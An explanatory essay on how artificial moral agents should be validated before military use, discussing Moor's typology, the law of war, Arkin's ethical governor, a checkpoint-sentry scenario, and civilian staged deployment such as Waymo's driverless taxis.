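# How artificial moral agents should be validated before military deployment

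## What an artificial moral agent is and how weapons are validated

An artificial moral agent is a machine designed to take moral or legal reasons into account when it chooses what to do. Researchers in machine ethics, a field shared by computer science and moral philosophy, have worked on such machines for about two decades. Their work matters to armed forces because some weapons already select their own targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war among states, defines an autonomous weapon system in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) as one that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. A weapon can meet that definition without any moral reasoning, as a landmine does.

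Suppose, though, that someone built a weapon that did weigh reasons for and against firing. What its makers would have to show before a state could responsibly send it to war depends on what kind of agent it is, which legal duties apply to its use, and what counts as evidence.

### Four kinds of ethical machine

The usual starting point is the philosopher James Moor's typology in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). The broadest category, the ethical impact agent, covers any machine whose actions have moral consequences, intended or not. A digital watch qualifies if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. The robotic camel jockeys in Qatar, which reduced the exploitation of child riders, are a more serious example. An implicit ethical agent has moral considerations built into its design, usually as safety features. A cash machine checks the balance before it pays out, and a cockpit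 alarm warns the pilot that the ground is near, but neither device reasons about morality. An explicit ethical agent can identify morally relevant information in a variety of situations, work out what to do, and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Full ethical agents, of whom normal adult humans are the standard example, make the same sorts of judgement and also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something).

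Moor wanted researchers to aim at explicit agents and leave full agents to speculation. Moor thought consciousness mattered less than critics supposed, because a chess program can play well without being aware that it is playing, so long as it receives the right information and processes it well. Moor took more seriously the objection that ethics depends heavily on common sense. Computers then lacked common sense and coped badly with open, unpredictable surroundings, and war is among the least predictable.

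*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) points out that Moor never defines a moral agent and that an autopilot may not be an agent at all. Later work still draws on his four categories. *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents* (Aijaz, 2024) identifies artificial moral agents with Moor's explicit kind, and Czyszczoń (2025) has reassessed how useful the categories are to regulators under the European Union's AI Act.

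The word "agent" can mislead because in ordinary moral talk it implies someone to blame. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe two attempts to clarify it. The philosopher Kenneth Himma requires a moral agent to make free choices, to deliberate about what it ought to do, and to understand and apply moral rules correctly in standard cases. Himma thinks this takes consciousness, which present machines do not appear to have. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders require less for what they call accountability. They hold an agent accountable for something if the agent is its source and it can be morally assessed, but responsibility also requires the right intentional states. A machine that shot a harmless driver would be accountable in this sense, but that alone would not make it fit to be punished, and Aijaz denies such machines legal personhood. The working sense of "artificial moral agent" is similarly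 limited to what the machine does with reasons, and leaves the blame with the people who build, approve and use it.

Testers also need different evidence for implicit and explicit agents. If a gun's mount physically cannot turn towards a village, an engineer can establish its safety in that respect by showing that the mount cannot turn that far. An explicit agent can point at the village but is supposed to refrain for good reasons, so the tester has to show that it chooses well across situations that nobody has listed in advance.

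### Rules and examples

Designers have two basic ways of giving a machine moral knowledge. In the top-down approach, they write principles as rules, and the machine checks each possible action against them. For a gun, the program might first turn sensor readings into statements (this is a vehicle, it is inside the zone, it has ignored a warning) and then block the trigger unless every condition on a list holds. The roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", a software check on a weapon's proposed actions, works this way. A large advantage of this approach is that a lawyer can read the rules. But if the sensors mistake a pram for a mortar, the program will apply its rules correctly to a false statement.

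In the bottom-up approach, designers show the system many cases along with people's judgements about them, and training adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match those judgements. No line of the program states the principle the system ends up following. Today's language models are built this way. They first learn to predict text from enormous collections of writing, and developers then train them further on examples and ratings of good answers. Developers often use written principles to guide the second stage, so the result is partly a hybrid of the two approaches. Such a model can fluently explain the considerations for and against firing on a car, but those considerations may not have produced its choice. Aijaz observes that even experts find it almost impossible to decipher how a system of this kind reached a decision.

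Tolmeijer and colleagues found 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines, some based on rules, some on learning and some on both. Their count includes both existing machines and designs described in enough detail to build, and it predates the wide use of conversational language models. The field therefore appears small and experimental.

### What the law of war demands

*Additional Protocol 1*, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, contains the three duties that matter most in an attack. The ICRC also finds them in customary law, which binds states that never joined the treaty.

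Under the rule of distinction, the parties to a conflict must tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and direct their operations only against combatants and military objects. A person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. The law also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. In an example from the ICRC, civilians fleeing in trucks could trigger a weapon meant for similarly shaped utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over.

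Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Bringing down an occupied block of flats to kill one lookout on the roof would break this rule. The treaty gives no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, and both vary with the time and place of the strike.

Even when the target is lawful, the attacker must take precautions. They must do what is feasible to check what the target is, choose means that spare civilians, give warning where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that it would break the other rules. For example, a commander may have to wait if a school bus pulls up beside an ammunition lorry.

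These duties fall on people. In the ICRC's view, people cannot delegate to a machine the judgement that an attack is lawful. It considers an attack to begin when the weapon is activated, so whoever activates it must already have assessed every strike it might make, anywhere in its area and at any time until it stops. The builder of an artificial moral agent hopes the machine can make some of these judgements much closer to the moment it fires. That could help, but on the ICRC's reading, a machine's built-in safeguards do not by themselves fulfil the commander's duty to take precautions.

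### Verification, validation and legal review

Verification shows that a system meets its specification, while validation shows that it does what its real use requires. Suppose a specification requires a gate camera to recognise a speeding car at 150 metres in 99 of 100 test recordings, and the camera passes verification. If every recording was made on a dry summer day and the gate stands in a valley that fills with fog, the camera is still unfit for the job.

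Military testers call the process of gathering such evidence TEVV (testing, evaluation, verification and validation). In *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues argue that testers should verify and validate the trained soldiers and the machine together. This makes sense because an operator who trusts a decent machine too much can still produce a bad result. They also point to a neglected stage between development and operation, when a unit configures the system for a particular mission. Results from tests completed before that stage may no longer apply to the system the unit deploys.

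Legal review is a separate exercise. Article 36 of *Additional Protocol 1* obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article prescribes no test method or error rate. A lawful weapon can be too unreliable for any commander to want, and reviewers need performance data, but good performance is not enough to make a weapon lawful. For example, a gun that hits what it aims at 999 times in 1,000 may still fail the review if it cannot recognise surrender and its users intend to use it against infantry.

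The ICRC holds that a reviewer must be able to understand, predict and explain what the weapon will do in its expected uses. If its way of selecting or engaging targets changes, for instance because the software keeps learning, the state must review it again. This is a difficulty for a learned moral agent, which is attractive partly because it might adapt. National policy can add requirements, as the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 does for autonomous weapons. States have also been discussing a draft text under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of arms. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft calls for testing in realistic and variable operational environments and for targeting functions that are adequately predictable and reliable. The draft is not binding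 and doesn't define "adequately" in numbers.

### The sentry at the checkpoint

Heijnen and colleagues describe an urban base that attackers have struck for months with car bombs. The cars look like ordinary traffic, and the drivers accelerate as they near the gate. The base commander installs rapid-fire guns that can fire automatically inside a set zone once a human guard gives the order. The guns may hit bystanders, and the guard may misjudge a car.

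An autonomous sentry has replaced the human guard, and a vehicle is speeding towards the gate. The driver may be a suicide bomber, or the car may just as well hold a frightened family who have heard shooting behind them and are seeking safety at the base. At 60 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 17 metres a second, so a sentry that first detects it at 150 metres has nine seconds to flash a warning light, lower a barrier, fire a warning shot or shoot to kill. The law requires it to presume that people are civilians when in doubt. Yet a sentry that holds its fire at the slightest doubt will sooner or later let through a bomber who kills the people at the gate.

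A validator, meaning whoever has to judge whether the sentry is fit for this gate, would need to know at least the following:

- How often it fires on harmless vehicles, how often it lets a bomb through, and how human guards do at the same task with the same nine seconds.
- How many of the cars that speed towards the gate are in fact dangerous. Say that 1,000 do so in a year and ten carry bombs. A sentry that recognises 90% of the bombers and wrongly condemns 5% of the others would fire on nine bombers and about 50 harmless cars, a terrible result from a detector that sounds accurate.
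- What its sensors pick up at night, in dust or through a dirty windscreen, and what it does when it cannot tell.
- Whether it tries the barrier and the warning before the gun, whether drivers understand the warning, and whether it stops if someone gets out with raised hands.
- What happens once the enemy has studied it. Attackers might learn to approach slowly, or feed its sensors false signals. The ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime, partly because somebody is trying to make them fail.
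- How closely the test conditions matched this road and this population, and who may alter the software or the settings afterwards.
- Whether the reasons it reports are the ones that moved it.
- Who can switch it off in time, and who answers for a wrongful engagement, an attack on someone whom the law or the orders in force protect.

Some of these can be settled by counting. Others require a moral judgement about the machine's judgement, such as whether the sentry gave the right weight to the possibility that a family was present, and it is much less clear how to test that.

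### How much moral reasoning weapons contain in 2026

According to the ICRC, militaries now typically use autonomous weapons against missiles and other projectiles, radars and warships. Most operate only where civilians are absent or where barriers keep them out. Many are fixed in place, and a human operator supervises almost all of these weapons in real time and can intervene. The weapon matches sensor readings, such as a shape, a speed or a radar signature, to a stored target profile, which involves no moral reasoning. In Moor's terms, these weapons are at best implicit ethical agents, tools whose good behaviour comes from the limits people put around them, and a plain landmine is only an ethical impact agent.

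The limits are loosening. The ICRC points to artificial intelligence in targeting, swarms, a broader range of targets, and offensive systems such as loitering munitions, which wait over an area until they find something to strike. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, warned that a race towards greater autonomy in weapons was "already well under way", as Al-Monitor (2026) reported. They described the autonomous targeting of humans as a moral red line that the world was dangerously close to crossing, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). The checkpoint sentry, which would fire on a car because of who might be in it, is very close to that line. But greater autonomy does not bring moral reasoning with it, since a drone can search a larger area for longer without weighing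 any moral considerations.

In 2009 Moor called even a sophisticated explicit ethical robot futuristic. Language models, now in daily use, do part of what such a robot would do. Given a description of a hard case, they name the competing considerations and reach a verdict. None of the weapons in the ICRC's account works that way, although military secrecy limits what outsiders can know about programmes in development. A sentry that weighs reasons is still a proposal, though its parts exist separately, and people already disagree about how to validate it.

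There are four main positions in that dispute. Some hold that a state may field such a machine, and perhaps ought to, once it commits fewer wrongful engagements than human soldiers do in the same task. Others want it to prove its moral reasoning in civilian work first, where mistakes do less harm and more people can examine them. A third group accepts only trials in military conditions, followed by limited uses in which commanders raise the stakes gradually. Opponents of all three positions argue that no test result could justify letting a machine choose to kill a person.

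## The case for fielding machines once they outperform human soldiers

The case for fielding a machine once it commits fewer wrongful engagements than soldiers do comes mostly from Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who developed the ethical governor. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin claims that robots can behave "more ethically than human soldiers are capable of performing", though he does not expect any robot to behave perfectly in battle. If they did behave more ethically, fewer civilians would die, and Arkin thinks that justifies the work even though the machines would still sometimes kill the wrong people.

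Arkin gives six reasons for expecting this. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure, and it can be sacrificed. It could carry better sensors than human eyes, including radar that sees through walls. It would feel no fear or anger. It need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin thinks this tendency helped cause the American cruiser USS Vincennes to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot could also combine information from many sources faster than a person can. If it worked alongside soldiers, it could report their violations, and its presence might restrain them.

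These are forecasts. Arkin lists telling combatants from non-combatants among the "daunting problems" still unsolved, and says it is too early to know whether the project will succeed.

### The 2006 survey

The argument also relies on a low estimate of soldiers' ethical conduct. Arkin's main evidence is the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). Its team collected anonymous questionnaires from 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq in late summer 2006 and held focus groups. The survey was the fourth in a series on mental health and the first to include questions on battlefield ethics (Wood, 2007, *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*).

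About 10% of the troops said they had mistreated non-combatants, which meant needlessly damaging their property or hitting or kicking them. Some 17% agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. On other questions the two services differed, according to Arkin and, for the torture figure, the news agency AP:

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Non-combatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
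| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would allow torture to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Had faced an ethical situation without knowing how to respond | 28% | 31% |

The figures are grim, but they are a poor standard for approving a machine. They cover one country's troops in one war, and AP reported that officials had chosen the units with the most combat exposure, so the sample was not typical even of that force. The troops reported on themselves, and each decided what counted as "necessary". Attitudes are also weak evidence of conduct. Major General Gale Pollock, then the army's acting surgeon general, insisted that troops who had such thoughts were not acting on them, although one in ten had admitted to mistreatment.

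Published accounts of the survey also differ slightly. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives 13% of soldiers for property damage alone, which is more than the official 10% for damage and violence together. Either figure reflects poorly on the soldiers, but the difference would matter to anyone who wanted to use the number as a threshold.

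More seriously, the figures Arkin takes from the survey give the share of people who did or believed something, not the rate of wrongful engagements. The checkpoint validator needs to know how often a guard shoots at a harmless car. A gun on a fixed mount cannot kick anybody, so it would do better than the soldiers on the survey's question about kicking people without being any safer for drivers.

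The human baseline can also improve with training. Warner and colleagues studied an American brigade in Iraq whose leaders held 60- to 90-minute discussions with their troops, based on clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*. Before the training, 13.6% of 397 soldiers reported needless damage to property. About three months afterwards, 5.0% of 421 did. Reports of hitting or kicking civilians fell from 6.1% to 3.3%, a drop that could be due to chance. The researchers could not randomise the training, and they compared two samples from the brigade without tracking individuals. But the second sample had seen more combat, the strongest predictor of misconduct they measured, so one would have expected it to report more misconduct. A robot that behaved slightly better than this brigade in August 2007 might have compared unfavourably with it the following spring.

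### How the ethical governor works

Arkin's remedy for human failings, the governor, takes its name from the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits. When the control system proposes to fire, the governor goes through these steps:

1. It turns sensor readings and outside intelligence into statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital". Each identification carries a degree of certainty, and planners set the minimum before the mission. Below that minimum the robot may not fire, though it may manoeuvre for a better look.
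2. It compares the statements with a list of prohibitions. Those drawn from the law of war stay in permanent memory, and changing them takes special two-key permission. Others come from the rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force, and planners load these for each mission. A single match blocks the shot.
3. It looks for an obligation to fire. Unless the rules of engagement positively require an attack, the robot does nothing, so holding fire is the default even against a lawful target.
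4. It estimates the collateral damage. The program searches through the available weapons and release points for the combination that destroys the target with the least harm to others. It then consults a table that sets tolerable harm against the target's military importance on a scale of one to five. At level one the table permits no collateral damage, and at level five it permits a high degree.
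5. If the shot fails any of these checks, the robot holds fire, informs its operator which constraint stood in the way, and replans.

A human operator can override a machine's refusal to fire. In *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, the philosopher Don Howard (2023) gives the example of the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015. Howard argues that a drone built to Arkin's design would not have fired on the hospital by itself and would have warned its operator of a possible war crime, but that the operator could still have ordered the strike. Even for the drone to hold fire, someone would have had to load the hospital's coordinates, or the sensors would have had to recognise the building's markings.

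At the checkpoint, the speeding car crosses the 150-metre line and the control system proposes to shoot. The system can easily establish that a vehicle is inside the zone and travelling at 60 kilometres an hour, but it is harder to establish that the driver is an attacker. The detector in the earlier example flagged nine bombers and about 50 harmless cars, so a flagged car has only about a 15% chance of carrying a bomb. If planners have demanded 90% certainty, the governor blocks the shot. The sentry can still flash its light and lower the barrier to learn more before the car reaches the gate, nine seconds after crossing the line. Braking would settle whether the car is a threat. An attack becomes more likely if the car keeps coming, but the driver may still be a terrified parent.

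Suppose instead that the planners had set the threshold at only 50%, and the driver's failure to stop raises the estimate to 60%. No prohibition applies. The rules of engagement require the sentry to stop suspected car bombs, and according to the damage estimate, there is an angle of fire that misses the people queuing outside. The sentry shoots, though by its own estimate it will be wrong in four out of ten such cases. The governor applied every rule correctly in both versions. The outcomes differed because of the threshold, which a person chose, perhaps weeks before. The override is little help, since an operator would have a few seconds at most to use it.

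The example also weakens Arkin's first reason for optimism, that a robot can sacrifice itself. This robot is guarding other people, and they could be harmed if it waits too long. Moving the sentry and its barrier well forward of the gate, with nobody nearby, would restore much of the advantage, but the governor does not control the layout of the base.

### What the prototype showed

Arkin's laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype of the governor and tested it in a simulator, where it controlled a drone hunting enemy troops. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers gathered for a funeral inside a zone where it was allowed to attack. The governor had no rule about mourners, but it blocked the strike because the cemetery counted as protected cultural property. In the other scenario, an enemy convoy was between a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a stationary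 taxi. The governor rejected weapon release points that would damage either building and found one that spared both, though the strike might kill the people in the taxi.

These runs verified that the logic worked as its designers intended, but they did much less to validate it. The simulator supplied the governor with correctly identified targets, and Arkin's team acknowledged that accurate identification in real combat was a major assumption of the research. The team made up the weapons' effects and the table of tolerable damage for the tests. No enemy tried to fool the drone. No human soldiers faced the same scenarios, so the tests could not show whether robots would do better than people. These limits are unsurprising in an early prototype, but a state could not field a weapon on such evidence.

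### Learned habits, certified in public

Critics of the governor object that nobody can write a rule for every contingency in war. Howard accepts this as a limit on Arkin's design and proposes to supplement the rules with learning. His proposal draws on virtue ethics, the moral tradition centred on good character and habit. Engineers would use the bottom-up approach to give a neural network habits of moral response, roughly as parents bring up a child. In *Artificial Moral Cognition*, Howard and Muntean propose a machine that finds moral patterns in data on human behaviour. *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)* describes a network that learns from such data to classify actions as right, wrong or neutral.

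The data in that model describe how humans typically behave, but Arkin's premise is that soldiers typically behave badly. A machine sentry trained on ordinary checkpoint shootings could learn the guards' panic along with their skill. Its developers would have to select good conduct for it to imitate, so they would need a standard of good conduct before training began. Howard responds to the worry about whose morality to teach by arguing that, at least in war, states have already agreed on one in the law of armed conflict. That law settles the broad principles, but the treaties give no figure for how sure a guard must be before firing on a car.

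Howard reports a different objection from Arkin, that a neural network is a "black box". It cannot reconstruct the reasoning behind its choice or justify the choice morally, and Arkin regards the ability to do this as a minimum requirement for a moral machine. Its operator also cannot reliably predict what it will do. Howard replies that people are unpredictable too and that their justifications are usually rationalisations after the fact, so he sees no reason to ask more of robots. He adds that research on explaining the decisions of neural networks is making progress.

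The reply is fair about justification, since courts martial judge soldiers without examining their brains, but it is weaker about prediction. Commanders have long experience of how frightened nineteen-year-olds behave, and one guard will not necessarily repeat another's mistake. But if an army installs the same network at 200 gates, a flaw that makes it misread a particular model of van is present at all of them at once. A plausible explanation constructed after the machine fires would not help the validator find that flaw. Under the ICRC's interpretation, a weapons reviewer must still predict and explain what the machine will do, even though soldiers are fallible.

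Howard would justify fielding such a machine by its performance. The proposed certification scheme, first set out in *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Weapons* (2022), builds on Article 36, the existing duty to review new weapons. Government experts meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons would specify what a weapon must be able to do for each kind of use. The British Brimstone missile, which can pick out its own targets within a set area, might only need to distinguish tanks from passenger vehicles, while a checkpoint sentry would have to make much finer distinctions. The experts would also set requirements for judging proportionality and recognising people who are out of the fight, and would agree on test protocols. Developers would then demonstrate the weapon in realistic scenarios without revealing its code or sensor designs, which Howard thinks states would never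 share. Each state would certify its own weapons and could file the certificate with the United Nations or the ICRC.

Howard chose this route because it seemed politically possible. The major military powers had refused a ban, but 174 states had ratified the protocol that contains Article 36, and the United States carried out reviews even though it had not ratified it. Howard concedes that some reviews are perfunctory, that few states have confirmed that they conduct them regularly, and that a state can avoid a review by calling a new weapon a modification of an old one.

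Howard observes that manufacturers already like to show off their weapons at arms fairs, but there they choose what to show. For a demonstration to count as evidence, somebody independent would have to pick the scenarios, keep them from the developer until the day, and publish the failures. Howard's comparison with aircraft control systems also suggests that demonstrations are not enough, because aviation regulators look at how a manufacturer designed and checked its software as well as at how the aircraft flies. With the code closed, the tests have to provide all the evidence, and the number of trials needed is itself a problem.

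### Is an ethical controller impossible?

In *Why We Should Not Build Autonomous Robotic Weapons*, Fleischman argues that the governor could never work, in which case there would be nothing to test. The argument starts from a claim by the logician A. N. Prior, which Gerdes and Øhrstrøm had applied to moral machines. Prior claimed that a formal system that captured all of moral reasoning would need a complete description of every relevant rule and every relevant aspect of the situation. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm thought programmers might still formalise important parts of ethics for a specific context. Fleischman replies that combat is too fluid to count as such a context, and concludes that Arkin's goal is impossible.

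Fleischman's objection fails as an answer to Arkin. Soldiers have no God's-eye view either, and Arkin claims only that a machine could make fewer mistakes than they do. Fleischman also moves from saying that the project is very difficult to saying that it is impossible, with little argument in between. And some military tasks are much more closed than others. Recognising a large red cross on a hospital roof, one of Howard's examples, does not require understanding the whole moral situation. Even *Robots and Respect*, which argues that autonomous targeting is ethically troubling, grants that the case for it in restricted domains is stronger than critics have usually admitted.

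Fleischman is more persuasive about software. Arkin blames the crew's psychology for the Vincennes disaster, while Fleischman points to an error in the ship's combat system. The system gave the climbing airliner a label it had used within the previous hour for a friendly fighter that was coming in to land, and the crew mistook the airliner for a descending attacker. All 290 people on the airliner died. The two explanations are compatible, since the crew expected an attack and received data that seemed to confirm one. But removing the crew would have left the faulty label in place, and a governor that trusted it would have treated the airliner as a fighter even though its reasoning was sound.

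So Fleischman's argument does not rule out testing a governor, but it is a reason not to treat success in one setting as proof of general moral competence. A sentry that passed its tests at this gate would need new tests before it guarded a convoy. A separate objection is that a machine might pass every such test without acting for moral reasons, and measuring its error rate cannot resolve that.

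### Which human should the machine beat?

Arkin's wording does not settle which soldiers a machine must outperform. Behaving better than soldiers "are capable of" would mean outperforming the best of them, but Howard interprets the requirement as outperforming the average soldier. The philosopher Erich Riesen sets a lower standard in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Riesen argues that a state should spare its troops needless danger, trauma and guilt, so a machine need only obey the law of war as well as the average human-operated system, such as a drone. But a machine that only matches that system brings civilians no benefit, and they are the ones who suffer if the testers have overestimated it. Riesen also argues that robots could take risks that let them use non-lethal force. If so, they should perform better than human-operated systems in the trials.

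The average soldier is a sensible comparison if the machine replaces whoever would otherwise have stood at the gate, but some soldiers are much more likely to do harm than others. In the 2006 survey, troops with high levels of anger or heavy combat experience were nearly twice as likely as others to mistreat civilians, so a commander could improve on the average by keeping them away from the checkpoint. Duck of Minerva's *Ethical Robots on the Battlefield?* (2017) argues that claims about more ethical robots arise partly because people underestimate human capacities, and the effect of 90 minutes' training in Iraq gives that view some support. If machines had to match the best soldier instead, less careful guards would go on making avoidable mistakes while engineers worked toward that standard, because no army can post its most careful sergeant at every gate.

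Comparing an autonomous machine with a soldier aided by the same technology is a harder test than comparing it with an unaided soldier, and a more useful one for someone deciding what to buy. Better sensors and faster collection of intelligence can help a human guard as well as a robot, and the governor could in principle block a person's trigger as it blocks a machine's. A guard who watches the road by camera from a bunker also has much less reason to shoot in self-defence. Full autonomy adds speed and freedom from fear, anger and wishful thinking. Those advantages may be decisive in nine seconds, but they have to be measured. Suppose that, in trials with the same approaching cars, unaided guards fired on eight of every 100 harmless ones, the autonomous sentry on five, and guards with the new sensors and the governor on three, and that all of them stopped the same number of bombs. The sentry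 would pass Arkin's test because it outperformed the unaided guards, but equipping the guards would be the better choice.

The opposite result is also possible. Aided guards may defer to a screen, as the Vincennes crew did, or spend their nine seconds interpreting it. A fair trial would therefore include all three arrangements and use guards who had trained with the equipment.

Even a machine that outperformed soldiers in such a trial might not reduce civilian deaths. Fleischman worries that technological superiority makes states readier to go to war. Riesen answers that the same is true of anything that makes fighting safer for one's own side, and that the size of the effect is an empirical question. For example, if a machine sentry halves the rate of wrongful shootings per car, but its low cost leads an army to open three times as many checkpoints, each as busy as before, 50 percent more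 harmless people will be shot.

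## The case for proving moral reasoning in civilian work first

Comparing a machine sentry with soldiers requires a long record of its decisions, which a new machine doesn't have. Its developers could start building that record in civilian work, where the machine would be unarmed but would still make hard choices about people. An army would begin testing it for war only if it did well there.

Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt argue in *Taming the Killer Robot* that civilian and military machines use similar methods for similar tasks and can go wrong in similar ways, for instance by misrecognising somebody. This is an important premise for proving moral reasoning in civilian work first, but the three authors want armed forces to borrow civilian norms and do not ask for a civilian trial. The case for a trial is reconstructed here from the practice of companies, regulators and safety researchers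 who were not writing about weapons.

### What a civilian stage offers

Suppose the developers of the checkpoint sentry first install it, without the gun, at the entrance to a hospital. Cars arrive too fast there too, and some of the drivers are frightened or in pain. The machine has to choose between flashing a warning, lowering a barrier and calling a guard. Lowering the barrier wrongly usually delays someone for a few seconds or dents a bonnet. A delay could occasionally kill a patient, but people can correct most of the machine's errors.

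The hospital would also produce more evidence. If 50 cars a day approach too fast, the machine makes about 18,000 decisions a year, compared with 1,000 at the checkpoint. Services that already operate at scale produce far more. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the driverless taxi company Waymo completed 1,528,823 rides in California in September 2026.

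That figure comes from a state regulator's data, which anyone can examine. Inspectors, journalists and the lawyers of injured drivers could ask for the hospital's footage, whereas an army would probably classify footage from its gate. Consent is also easier at the hospital, because staff can agree to the trial and people who would rather avoid the machine can be given a second entrance, but a family fleeing gunfire does not have that choice.

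But the hospital would see almost no car bombers. Its 18,000 decisions would show how often the machine is wrongly suspicious, the error that kills innocent drivers at a checkpoint, and almost nothing about how often it lets an attacker through. A machine that let every car through would have a perfect record of sparing harmless drivers. The developers would have to add mock attacks, which would test the machine only against the kinds of attack that the people staging them had imagined.

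### Which civilian work?

Driving, care work, clinical triage, disaster response and policing would all test different things.

| Work | What the machine decides | Cost of a mistake | How often it decides | Likeness to combat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | When to brake, give way or swerve | Usually minor damage, sometimes death | Constantly | Fast choices among strangers, but few moral dilemmas |
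| Care robots | Whether to accept a refusal of medicine or call a nurse | Distress, a missed dose, occasionally worse | Many times a day | Low: it knows the person, and nobody is attacking |
| Clinical triage | Whom to treat first | Avoidable suffering or death | Many times a day in a busy hospital | Competing lives and little time, but no choice to harm |
| Disaster response | Where to search and whom to help first | Avoidable death | Rarely | Confusion, damage and poor information, but no enemy |
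| Policing | Whether someone is a threat and how much force to use | Wrongful arrest, injury or death | Encounters are common, serious force is rare | High: people resist and deceive, though the law on force is stricter |

The civilian work that most resembles combat has the fewest advantages as a first test. A police robot would have to judge threats, as the sentry does, but it could kill someone by mistake, and the people it stopped would not have agreed to the trial. Driving, by contrast, supplies enormous amounts of data but requires very little moral reasoning.

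Triage is a reasonable compromise because it requires a choice between people's interests and happens often. Disaster response adds rubble and confusion, and some of the technology already serves both civilian and military purposes. *DARPA Triage Challenge* (Pamplin, 2026) describes a Pentagon-funded competition for systems that locate, assess and prioritize casualties after a mass-casualty event. Such a system could work after an earthquake or a bombardment, but it looks for injuries, not the hostile intent that a checkpoint sentry has to detect.

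Experts often disagree about the right answer in triage. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) therefore presents a set of triage scenarios that labels each answer by the values it expresses, such as fairness or risk aversion, and marks no single answer correct. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), which uses these scenarios, a model set to give great weight to "moral desert" treats a person who tried to stop a thief before it treats the thief. Whether that is a success depends on whether medics should consider desert at all.

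### How driverless taxis expanded

Self-driving cars are the fullest example of staged release. In 2009, Google began the project that became Waymo. The public could first ride in its driverless cars in 2020, in Phoenix. The company expanded to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and started a small service in Austin in 2024. Each step widened the operating envelope, the places and conditions in which the system may act.

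In California, a company needs separate permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test self-driving cars with a safety driver, to test them without one and to deploy them commercially. It also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers. The department can also suspend permits, as it did with Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023 after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

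Waymo judges whether its cars are ready with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. It uses the crash record to check that judgment afterward. The safety case had to come first, because there was no record of driverless trips when the first one was approved. Developers of moral agents would also have to approve a first deployment without such a record, and a civilian stage lets them do so where a mistake is likely to do less harm.

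Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that they had 55 fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a 95% reduction. That implies about three such crashes instead of 58. The cars also had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury. The counts include crashes that were the other driver's fault.

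An independent study found a smaller effect in the same direction. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

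One lesson a military validator could take from these figures is that the human baseline has to be local. In Waymo's data, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's cars have 0.56 and 0.67. The cars perform about equally well in both cities, but their advantage over human drivers looks much larger in San Francisco because people crash more there. An artificial sentry could likewise appear much better than human guards just because its makers tested it at a badly run gate.

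A count of accidents means little without a measure of exposure. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that the company's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, although the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so the IIHS researchers could not calculate how often their cars crash. For a robot sentry, the equivalent of mileage is the number of harmless cars that approached it. If an army published only the number of wrongful shootings, outsiders could not judge its machines.

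This much openness may not be enough as the fleets grow. To make a fair comparison, the researchers had to read crash reports one by one and decide which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported. They judged that only 22% of the 736 crashes qualified. *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS announcement, calls this method unsustainable as deployments expand. It also limits its results to the vehicles it studied. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) raise a related reservation, that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

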